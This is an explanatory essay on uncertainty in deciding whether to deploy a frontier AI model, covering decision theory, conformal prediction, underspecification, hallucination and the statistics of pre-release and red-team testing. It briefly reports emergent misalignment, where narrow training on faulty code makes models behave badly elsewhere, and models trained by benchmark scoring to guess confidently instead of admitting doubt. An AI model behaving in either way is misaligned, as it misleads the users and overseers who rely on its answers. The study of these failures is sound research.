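# Uncertainty about AI and the decision to deploy it

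## What does it mean to be uncertain about a technology?

A society deciding whether to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system has incomplete knowledge of the system and of the people and institutions that will use it. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have distinguished several kinds of incomplete knowledge, and they recommend acting differently under each. Most of these distinctions come from work on business profits, climate policy and the philosophy of risk, and they apply to AI with some adjustment.

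Suppose a company has just finished a new frontier system, meaning a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable yet built, together with the tools it can use. The company's staff and a few outside testers spent six weeks testing it and found nothing alarming, but they tried only a small part of what customers will ask it to do. There is no generally accepted estimate of how the system will affect employment, schooling or public debate. The board can release it to everyone, release it to a few customers, or hold it back.

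Engineers make such a model by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. They then train it further on examples and graded answers so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Nobody writes down the rules by which it answers, so developers depend on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. A company may release a model through its own servers, where it can later withdraw access, or publish the parameters, which it cannot take back once others have copies.

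### Four grades of ignorance

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, gave separate meanings to "risk" and "uncertainty", which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. Under risk, a person knows how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty, no such group exists, usually because the situation is close to unique. A firm faces risk if its model has sorted ten million customer emails and staff have checked a sample, because it can say what share the model will missort next week, provided those emails resemble the earlier ones. Whether a criminal will use the board's new model to break into a hospital's computers within a year is a matter of Knightian uncertainty. Both outcomes are easy to list, but nobody has a record of comparable releases from which to work out how likely each one is.

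Knight did not think the distinction between risk and uncertainty always changes what people do. He observed that someone facing a single case turns a hunch into odds and acts on them as on any other odds. The distinction matters when there are many cases, because an insurer can then pool scattered losses into a steady cost. Frontier AI releases give an insurer little to pool, because there are few of them, each model differs from the last, and one fault can affect every customer at the same time.

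*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the policy institute RAND, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links causes to effects, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. The effect of AI on young workers' wages over twenty years is an example. One economist expects AI to replace junior staff and another expects it to make them more productive, so they disagree about the causal model. A trade union and a shareholder may also disagree about whether a given result is good. The economists cannot settle their disagreement by testing their models against data, because that requires repeatedly comparing forecasts with outcomes, and outcomes so far in the future will not be known in time.

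Unawareness means not having thought of an outcome or an option. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if that person could factor it into the decision immediately, without more evidence or reflection. By this definition, unawareness depends on the person and the moment. An engineer may know of a danger that the board never discusses. Amazon gave up an AI hiring tool because its engineers could not stop the tool from favouring men. A team that had compared such a tool with human recruiters only on speed and cost would have been unaware of the outcome that mattered most. Knight had already described something similar when he wrote of "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment.

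The vocabulary for uncertainty is unsettled. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022), the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, lists "fundamental", "radical", "deep", "great" and "genuine" as names for severe uncertainty. *Defining uncertainty*, a paper on models used in policy advice, reports that the regulatory and management sciences have no common terminology either.

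### What each grade takes away from the standard calculation

According to the standard theory of rational choice, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the board values an uneventful release at 10, a release that leads to serious misuse at −50, and holding the model back at 0. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that a release would lead to serious misuse.

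Release: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

Hold back: 1 × 0 = 0

The board should release. Lempert and colleagues criticize the use of this method for long-range questions, but they grant that it is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold.

Under Knightian uncertainty, the board cannot assign the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. This is a serious loss because the recommendation depends on them. Holding back is better if the chance of misuse exceeds one in six, and the board may not be able to tell from six weeks of clean tests whether the chance is one in ten or one in five. Decision theorists have rules that do without probabilities, but these rules have drawbacks. Under deep uncertainty, the board may also lack the values and a causal model of which outcomes follow from which act. A hospital that rates serious misuse at −100 would hold the model back, because the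 board's own probabilities then give release an expected value of −1. Lempert and colleagues also worry that where the data support many forecasts, each party will pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

When the board is unaware of a possible outcome, its calculation still looks complete. Suppose it has overlooked an outcome with a probability of 2 per cent and a value of −300. The correct expected value would be 0.88 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.02 × (−300) = −2.2. But the board's own probabilities added up to one, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the missing term.

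One possible repair is to add a line for whatever nobody has thought of. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) builds a theory in which a decision-maker holds beliefs about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences and assigns a utility to consequences she cannot yet imagine. The theory shows how such a person could choose consistently, but it does not give the board the number to put on that line.

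Bradley and Drechsler, in *Types of uncertainty*, explain why repairs of this sort have a drawback. Besides ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world, they distinguish three other kinds. An agent may be unable to put precise values on consequences, may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, or may be unsure how to list all the states. They write that uncertainty can be "transformed but not eliminated", since one can redescribe all of these as uncertainty about facts, but that uncertainty then becomes much more severe.

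### Hansson's types and the diagnosis of AI policy

The grades rank how much a decision-maker doesn't know. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson instead sorts uncertainty by what it is about. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) applies six of Hansson's types to public policy on AI. The published version of his scheme has eight, according to Andreoletti and colleagues. The examples in the table come from the board's decision.

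| Type | Uncertainty about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | States of the world | How often the model gives a wrong drug dose |
| Possibilistic | What has been, is or will be possible | Whether users can combine the model with other software to do something no tester tried |
| Interactional | Interactions with other agents | Whether a rival will release first |
| Value | One's own values | How much privacy to give up for better medical advice |
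| Structural | The shape and limits of the decision problem | Whether the choice concerns one model or a whole line of successors, and who should make it |
| Linguistic | The meaning of expressions | What counts as "AI" or as "serious misuse" |

Hansson points out in *Uncertainty and Control* that textbook problems assume the decision-maker knows the options and potential outcomes, whereas real decisions usually start out much less well defined. Nordström describes a decision as made under "great uncertainty" when several of its basic elements (the outcomes, the options, or the problem itself) are unknown at once. She argues that AI policy qualifies for three reasons. First, AI has no agreed definition, which produces linguistic uncertainty, and also structural uncertainty because officials cannot define the problem or list their options without one. Second, designers build AI systems to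 find solutions that the designers did not foresee, so the outcomes of using them are open, which produces possibilistic uncertainty. Third, private firms develop the technology faster than governments can regulate it, so officials face interactional uncertainty because they depend on choices they do not control.

Nordström thinks some new technologies are much more predictable than others. Engineers improved the combustion engine in small steps that observers could largely foresee, and better batteries raise fewer difficult policy questions than agricultural biotechnology does. She places AI at the more uncertain end, with climate change and biodiversity. She was writing about narrow AI (systems with one defined goal) in the public sector, but her point about open outcomes applies more strongly to a frontier system, which developers sell for no single purpose. *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial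 Intelligence policy issues for Aotearoa New Zealand* reaches a similar conclusion for that country and recommends policies that officials can adapt as they learn.

### Would more information help?

The most consequential part of Nordström's argument is her claim that information will not cure the condition. Agreed definitions and cooperation between firms and governments might remove the linguistic, structural and interactional uncertainty, she reasons, but the possibilistic uncertainty would remain. Officials who treat the whole problem as factual will therefore delay "until we know more", at a cost to society and with no better decision at the end. (Others describe the same bind as an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until the harm has happened.)

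However, she makes a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. The weaker version is that new facts will not *necessarily* reduce possibilistic or structural uncertainty, and nobody should expect time to resolve the problem. The stronger version is that more information will not reduce the uncertainty at all. Her reasons support only the weaker version, as examining each type of uncertainty shows.

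Research can reduce factual uncertainty. If the board wants to know how often the model gets drug doses wrong, its staff can ask a few thousand questions and count the errors. Research can only partly reduce possibilistic uncertainty, on which Nordström rests her case. A tester who gets the model to write working attack software has proved that it can, but a failed attempt proves much less, because another person with another method may succeed. Research can therefore identify dangers, but it cannot show that the list is complete. Sometimes it adds new dangers to the list and leaves the board feeling less sure than before, although it knows more.

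Linguistic and structural uncertainty can be reduced mainly through agreement. A legislature can stop arguing about the word "AI" and regulate models by some property that inspectors can measure. Interactional uncertainty shrinks when rivals disclose their plans or bind themselves by contract, not when a company does more work on its own model. Facts help least with uncertainty about values. A study can show how much privacy people would give up for a better medical service, but not whether the exchange is worth making. In *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments*, Elliott argues that some uncertainty in public-sector decisions is a valuable part of human judgment, and that technical work is wrong to treat it only as a limitation to minimise.

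Hansson's *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) had listed another kind that the six types do not single out, "uncertainty of reliance", which is doubt about whether one can trust information from others, such as experts. A regulator who has only the developer's own test results faces this uncertainty. More results from the same developer may not help much, but a smaller set from an independent laboratory might.

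Nordström is therefore right to warn against waiting for certainty, but her verdict on research is too strong. Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty*, an article on nanotechnology, put the point more carefully. He wrote that specialist knowledge is less able to solve problems of this kind than those of ordinary risk analysis, which implies that it can still help. Nordström also gives a better argument for not waiting, taken from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, that the cost of getting more information may far exceed the gain from a better decision. Whether it does will vary from one study to the next. A week of testing for a known danger may cost little, while a ten-year study of the labour market may end after the decision has stopped mattering.

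### Technical and social uncertainty

The board is uncertain about two things that are easy to confuse. Technical uncertainty is about how a given AI system will behave and what it can do. Social uncertainty is about how AI systems will affect institutions, work, knowledge and power over years or decades. Hansson's types of uncertainty occur in both, but the ways to resolve them differ between the two.

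Technical uncertainty concerns a system on the company's computers, which engineers can study before release. They can copy it, give it the same request a thousand times, or change one word and try again. Luciano Floridi and his co-authors, whom Nordström quotes, observe that nobody can know for sure that an application is safe without testing it in every possible context, which is impossible. Still, engineers can learn something about the system from each further test.

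Analysts of social uncertainty have only one society to study, and it changes while they study it. Lempert and colleagues stress that the long-term future also depends on decisions people will make then. Some of what the board would like to know is therefore not yet determined. Analysts can learn something from experience after release, especially where some places adopt a system earlier than others, but not from work on the model alone. Andreoletti and colleagues quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who contrasted roulette with the rate of interest twenty years ahead and held that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for the interest rate. The social effects of a frontier system seem much more like the interest rate than roulette.

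Either uncertainty can be large while the other is small. Engineers understood the telephone well but did not foresee what it would do to society. Similarly, a translation system with a carefully measured error rate could change, over a generation, how many people learn a foreign language. The opposite is true when a research group runs an untried robot controller in a locked hall. Nobody can predict the robot's next move, but hardly anything outside the hall depends on it. The board faces a good deal of both uncertainties with its new frontier system, and its six weeks of clean tests bear directly only on the technical one.

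## Why can no one be sure how a machine-learning system will behave?

Machine learning is a form of induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Training fits a model to a sample, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, and the model extrapolates from that sample when it handles a new case. Philosophers since David Hume have pointed out that past cases prove nothing about future ones unless we assume that the two are alike. Statisticians' guarantees rely on the same assumption and do not hold when it is false.

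Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, which are cases from the original sample that were not used in training. A good result is evidence about how the model will perform on further cases from the same source. It is weaker evidence under distribution shift, when the cases a system is used on differ from those in its training or testing. If a human expert succeeds at a hard task, we can often infer that they will succeed at an easier one, but this inference works badly for AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged", because these systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in an image.

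### A guarantee with a condition

Conformal prediction is a method that attaches a guarantee to the output of almost any model, and it shows exactly where the assumption enters. Suppose a hospital has a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. Staff take 99 photographs that played no part in training and whose diagnoses they know. For each one they compute a score for how badly the true diagnosis fits the model's output. They decide to tolerate an error rate, written α, of 10 per cent, so they sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. (With n photographs, it is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.) For each new patient, the method lists every diagnosis that scores no worse than the threshold. The guarantee is:

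P(the true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. The hospital's lists will therefore contain the right diagnosis between 90 and 91 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces longer lists.

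The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) explains why the new score is then equally likely to take any place among the scores. Here there are 100 places, and 90 of them are at or below the threshold. If the hospital buys a new camera or starts to serve a different district, the places are no longer equally likely and the 90 per cent guarantee no longer holds. In an example in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the data drifted over time and coverage fell far below a 90 per cent target for a substantial period.

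Even a change in how common each condition is can break the guarantee, because it is an average over all patients. The lists might contain the right diagnosis for 95 per cent of patients with common conditions but only 45 per cent of those with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare condition, the average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent. At a specialist clinic where four in ten do, the average falls to 75 per cent, although neither the model nor any disease has changed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this type of failure by resampling test images so that the diagnoses occur in different proportions.

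Statisticians can repair some of this damage. If only the mix of inputs or only the mix of diagnoses has changed, they can reweight the old cases to match the new mix, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) offers a way to estimate the lost coverage using unlabelled new cases. The hospital could also collect fresh photographs and set a new threshold. Each remedy requires some knowledge of the new conditions. The hospital can get this by photographing its next hundred patients, but the company board with its new frontier model has no sample of what customers will ask next year.

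For language models, the conditions are hard even to define. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, they include the words of the request, the user's goals, the form of the exchange and, in a benchmark, the scoring rule. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a study of models that predict how people behave in psychology experiments, shows how much performance can change when conditions shift. All fourteen specially trained models beat the best model without that training on types of experiment that had appeared in training, but only three did so on unfamiliar experiments.

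### Noise in the world and gaps in knowledge

Engineers want a model to signal when an input is unlike its training data. Many methods for this start by distinguishing aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with the toss of a fair coin, which a model cannot predict with better than 50 per cent accuracy no matter how much it is trained. More data can, however, reduce epistemic uncertainty.

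The most common way to measure the two parts uses entropy, which is zero bits when an outcome is certain and one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Engineers train several versions of a model, each with its own parameters θ, and compare their predictions of an outcome y for an input x. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, a paper that criticises the approach, give the formula:

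H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x)

The left side is the entropy of the versions' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of their separate predictions and stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the prediction and the parameters. It measures how far the versions disagree and stands for epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two equally credible versions predict whether a patient will react badly to a drug.

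| Probabilities from the two versions | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle row, each version has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and disagreement between the versions makes up the rest. The averaged prediction is 50 per cent in every row. A doctor who saw only that figure could not tell a reaction that is a matter of chance from one that a blood test might predict.

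Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division is much less firm than the formula suggests. In the last row, the formula puts epistemic uncertainty at its maximum, because the versions' predictions contradict each other completely. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how many models still fit the data, and by that definition it is almost zero, since only two candidates remain. Still others define it by how far the case is from the training data. Researchers also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. If engineers fit a straight line to points that lie on a curve, some error will remain however many points they collect. Some theorists call that error irreducible, while others say it can be reduced by fitting a curve instead.

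In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic measures also tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who compared many estimation methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two. At the upper end of that range, the second measure adds almost no information to the first.

The labels "aleatoric" (irreducible) and "epistemic" (reducible) are even less stable in conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The question is ambiguous, and no amount of training data will change that, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, but the chatbot can reduce it by asking "In which country?" Kirchhof and colleagues draw on the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that modellers choose which uncertainties to call reducible based on which ones they intend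 to reduce.

Researchers still use the distinction, however. Kirchhof and colleagues think it useful for deciding which data to train on next, but they ask anyone who uses the terms to define them and to state what the estimate is for. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that act through software tools, finds at least three sources of uncertainty that fit neither category well. It nevertheless keeps the two categories because they call for different responses. If a request is ambiguous, the agent has reason to ask the user, whereas if a fact is missing, it has reason to look it up or hand the task over.

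### Models that pass the same test and differ elsewhere

Models with the same test score can perform very differently under shift, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. On ordinary photographs, all 50 were right about 76 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to about 20 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary photographs hardly predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

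Underspecification differs from a better-known fault, in which the training data are misleading. Doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and one classifier came to rely on the ink. Retraining on the same photographs would probably reproduce that fault, whereas faults caused by underspecification vary from one trained copy to the next. D'Amour and colleagues also retrained an eye-disease detection model ten times, and its accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test.

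Those classifiers are now old, and later results on language models are mixed. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models for research of this kind in *PolyPythias*. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used some of them in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They found that the predictions of different runs of the larger models drew closer together late in training, while those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of rare words stayed far apart. The largest of these models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

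Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, scrambled the last part of a language model and retrained it with 80 different seeds on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the mixture, the smaller model's runs fell into two groups, only one of which could answer in the required format, while all runs of a model three times the size learned the format. Adding exam questions had the same effect as increasing the model's size. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, likewise found that diverse training data made models settle on stable grammatical rules.

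Large models have this problem too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Its scores varied more across three random seeds than with any change they made to the data or the method, although the language and length of its reasoning barely varied. Three runs is a small sample, but developers of frontier models have less evidence, because training one many times would cost too much.

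Some surprises have little to do with random seeds. Researchers discovered by accident that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as faulty code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a search for training schedules that would fit the examples equally well without causing the effect. The search found no strong cases, which suggests that the data and the original model largely determine the result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data. If so, better theory might have predicted it.

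### Would it help to see inside?

If two models pass the same tests by different rules, a developer may not be able to find those rules by looking inside the models. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether its results can be trusted. As the philosopher Emily Sullivan recounts in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Kathleen Creel later distinguished three kinds of opacity: functional (how the whole algorithm works), structural (how the code carries it out) and run (what happened on a particular run). A developer can read its own code and record a run, but it lacks an account of the procedure that billions of parameters jointly perform.

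Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a model's opacity does not by itself prevent us from learning about the world with it. Before discussing neural networks, she considers Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation, in which counters of two types sit on a board and each moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type. The board ends up segregated. We can learn from this that mild preferences could segregate a city, without knowing how a programmer coded the simulation or even whether it ran on a computer. To learn whether they do, we need evidence about real cities, which came only years later and was limited. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it blocks understanding more than opacity does.

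Her argument only partly helps the board, which wants to know what the model itself will do. Sullivan asks what we can learn about cities or diseases by using a model, and she grants that questions about how a model works require knowledge of its insides. A hospital could still have good reason to rely on an opaque model after years of checking its diagnoses against biopsies. But that record covers only the conditions in which the hospital collected it, and knowledge of the model's internal rule would be most valuable outside them. Sullivan argues in the later article that a greater inductive risk, meaning the chance and consequences of wrongly accepting a hypothesis, calls for both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. Philosophers still dispute how her idea applies to machine learning, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) is a recent contribution.

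By 2026, interpretability research, which tries to explain models from their internal computations, had produced useful results but was still a long way from a full account of how a frontier model works. Researchers had found patterns of activity that distinguish a model given "evil" instructions from the same model given "kind" ones, and had shown that narrow training can shift a model along such a pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a model's internal activity before the harmful training helped to predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* questions whether such explanations generalise, because they depend heavily on particular training sets.

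### Can a model report its own uncertainty?

Much of this uncertainty would be easier to manage if models reliably flagged their own doubtful answers. A model that did so would be calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the answers it gave with 80 per cent confidence would be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

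"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a paper written mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces language models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The paper proves that the model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with plausible errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

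Developers then train the model further and judge progress by tests that mostly give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues favour changing how the main benchmarks are scored rather than adding more special tests for false statements.

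A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no false statements, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore go too far in reading earlier results of this kind as showing that false statements can never be fully prevented. The theorem describes the drawback of imitating text well. Its predecessor also defined facts oddly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it could produce a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was true.

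Language models carry some usable information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite studies that predicted whether an answer was right from a model's internal activity, or from whether it answered related questions consistently. But consistency can mislead, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that several agents may agree because they share a training history and therefore the same errors. A model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, can also change when the data changes. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' eye-disease models were almost equally well calibrated on images from four familiar camera types but differed markedly on images from a fifth.

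Predicting a model's success from the outside has a similar limit. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated the demands of each test question and used the ratings to predict whether a language model would answer it correctly. On unfamiliar tasks, the predicted probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated but became worse at separating the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong.

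### What more data or research could change

More varied data would probably help most with the uncertainty that comes from narrow samples. The psychology models failed on unfamiliar experiments chiefly because their training covered a limited range of experiments, and the researchers behind the demand ratings expect better forecasts from test questions that cover more combinations of demands. Repeated training runs can expose underspecification where developers can afford them, and stress tests can then help developers choose among the resulting models. Interpretability might one day expose underspecification without repeated runs, though nobody can say when. Correcting the habit of guessing may require only a decision by the people who run the benchmarks.

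Other limits would remain even with perfect data about the past. A model cannot learn from its training what a user has left out of a request, although it can ask. Data collected before a release also cannot show how people will change their behaviour in response to it. Users find new purposes for a model, and developers adjust it to improve whatever score they are judged by. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore compares checking a language model to monitoring a system that keeps changing, rather than certifying a finished product.

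## How much can testing before release establish?

Even if the board's new model never changes after release and customers ask it exactly the sort of thing the testers asked, it could pass every test and still fail many times in use. Statisticians can calculate how many failures remain possible after a clean test record.

The testers draw 10,000 requests at random from the kind that customers will send, and the model fails on none of them. Call the model's true failure rate p and the number of trials n. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so one can look for the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

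(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, the "rule of three" gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, using the fact that ln(1 − p) almost equals −p when p is small. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If customers then use the model 10 million times a day, the trials cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day at that confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were claiming that no patient had died in their series of keyhole operations.

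The true number of failures could be well below the bound, or even zero. Someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, or about 1,000 failures a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that if the board uses the upper bound in an expected-utility calculation to be cautious, the result may be misleading. For example, an old model with a million clean uses would look a hundred times safer than a new one with 10,000, even if the two were equally safe. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. If a harm requires two safeguards to fail, analysts who multiply the upper bounds on their failure rates assume the worst about both at once.

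In other ways, the rule is too optimistic. It assumes that results are independent, but if the testers reworded 100 basic requests 100 times each, their 10,000 results might be worth little more than 100 independent ones. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a language model's answers are not always independent. The rule also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same after release and that the graders notice every failure. The graders must first agree on what a failure is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by numbers of uses, as above, and repeats the calculation under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts missing refusals and gibberish.

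### Software that must almost never fail

Three failures in 10,000 may be tolerable if a failure is a clumsy translation, but not if it is usable help with a weapon. Aircraft engineers met this difficulty decades ago, when regulators required some equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer could conclude from a period of perfect working. For an observer with no prior opinion of the software, the probability that it will run for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is:

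t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. A favourable prior opinion can shorten the test, but nearly all the confidence then comes from that opinion. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe beforehand that the software will last that long.

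The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

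Language models are easier to test than flight controls, because developers can run thousands of copies at once and need not wait for events in real time. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases. If a system receives one input a month in use, and testers can give it one every tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but thought that other doubts had become more important as a result, such as whether testers can trust the program that judges the results. This worry applies strongly to language models, because developers often use a second model as the grader. In a test of a million answers, the grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the failures that matter.

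Repairing the faults found in testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a military-style command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up early, leaving rarer ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers who want high confidence need another long run without failures after the last repair. AI developers have more reason to worry about this than most engineers, since retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

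Tests are still useful, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates which claims can be supported by red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose a regulator considers it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 such prompts or to 1 in 200. The testers then try 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench, and get no harmful answers. The probability of the higher rate falls from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, it falls only to about 44 per cent. Kaur examined eight test suites this way and concluded that they are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

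A better red team can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines a red team that would succeed against nine in ten unsafe models but only one in ten safe ones. If that team failed once, its failure would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers in the 1-in-1,000 case. If a team succeeded against nearly every model, safe or unsafe, its failure would provide almost no evidence. These numbers are illustrative. Measuring the real rates would require testing the red team on models whose safety was already known, and for the gravest harms there are few such models, if any.

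### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The rule of three uses only whether each answer passed or failed, not how close each pass came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, tried to use that missing information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test request, they measured an "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They could usually do this without collecting millions of answers. A language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce, so researchers can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly.

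Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues therefore took the ten highest in each test set and converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The researchers then used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. In one common type of case, it predicts that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted this line to their ten points and extended it.

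Suppose, for example, that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means that every tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The exponent for the worst request in 10,000 is then about −2.67, a probability of 1 in 460. For the worst in 100,000 it is about −1.78, or 1 in 60. The testers have probably not seen any harmful answers, yet they can predict that a customer who finds the right wording will soon get one.

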